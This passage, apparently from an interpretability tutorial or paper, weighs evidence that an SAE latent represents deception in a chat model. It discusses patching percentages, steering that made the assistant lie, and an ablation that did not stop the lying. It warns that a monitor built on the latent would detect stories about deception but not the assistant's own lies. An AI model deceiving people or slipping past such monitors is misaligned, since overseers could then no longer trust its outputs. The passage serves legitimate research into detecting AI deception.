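The results from larger SAEs are harder to dismiss. The model may have a general representation of deception that those SAEs split, or it may have several narrower ones that the smaller SAE merged. The successful recombination test gives some support to the first possibility, but a merged latent could also pass the test if the new situations involved the same kinds of deception as the old ones.

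Suppose patching the whole activation changes 81% of the answers about false beliefs, while patching only the latent's direction changes 62%. Then the information about deception at this site affects the answers, which makes the patching illusion less likely. But the direction carries only part of that information, and some of the rest may lie along other directions.

Strong steering with the direction made the assistant lie, but ablating the latent did not stop it from lying when instructed to. This result removes the support for the mechanism claim. Backup components could have hidden an effect, so the researchers cannot rule out that the latent plays a part in these lies, but they have no evidence that it does.

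The strongest sentence these results would justify is the following:

> At this layer of this chat model, the latent's direction is part of how the model represents that one person in a story is deceiving another, and the model uses it to work out what those people believe.

The sentence uses "part of" because the whole activation had a larger effect than the direction, and because results from the larger SAEs raised doubts about the latent as a unit. The researchers would have to rule out the alternatives before writing "the representation of deception" instead. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) makes a similar point about circuits. One example proves that a circuit of a given size can produce a behaviour, but showing that no smaller circuit can do so requires ruling out every smaller one.

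The restriction to one layer and one model is also necessary. *FlyHack* (2026) tested mechanistic claims on a model of the fly's visual system whose connections follow the wiring of a real fly brain. Even with that constraint, the circuits that met the paper's criterion varied between separately trained versions of the model. The paper recommends that such claims specify the model family, the intervention, the way of describing the circuit, and the trained version they apply to.

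The phrase "in a story" limits the claim to the texts the researchers tested. They have no evidence that the latent represents the assistant's own deception, let alone that it is a deceptive state. They could begin to extend the claim if they found that the latent was active when the assistant lied unprompted, and that ablating it changed how the assistant planned those lies. Until then, a developer who monitored the assistant with this latent could expect it to detect stories about deception, but would have no reason to expect it to detect the assistant's own lies.
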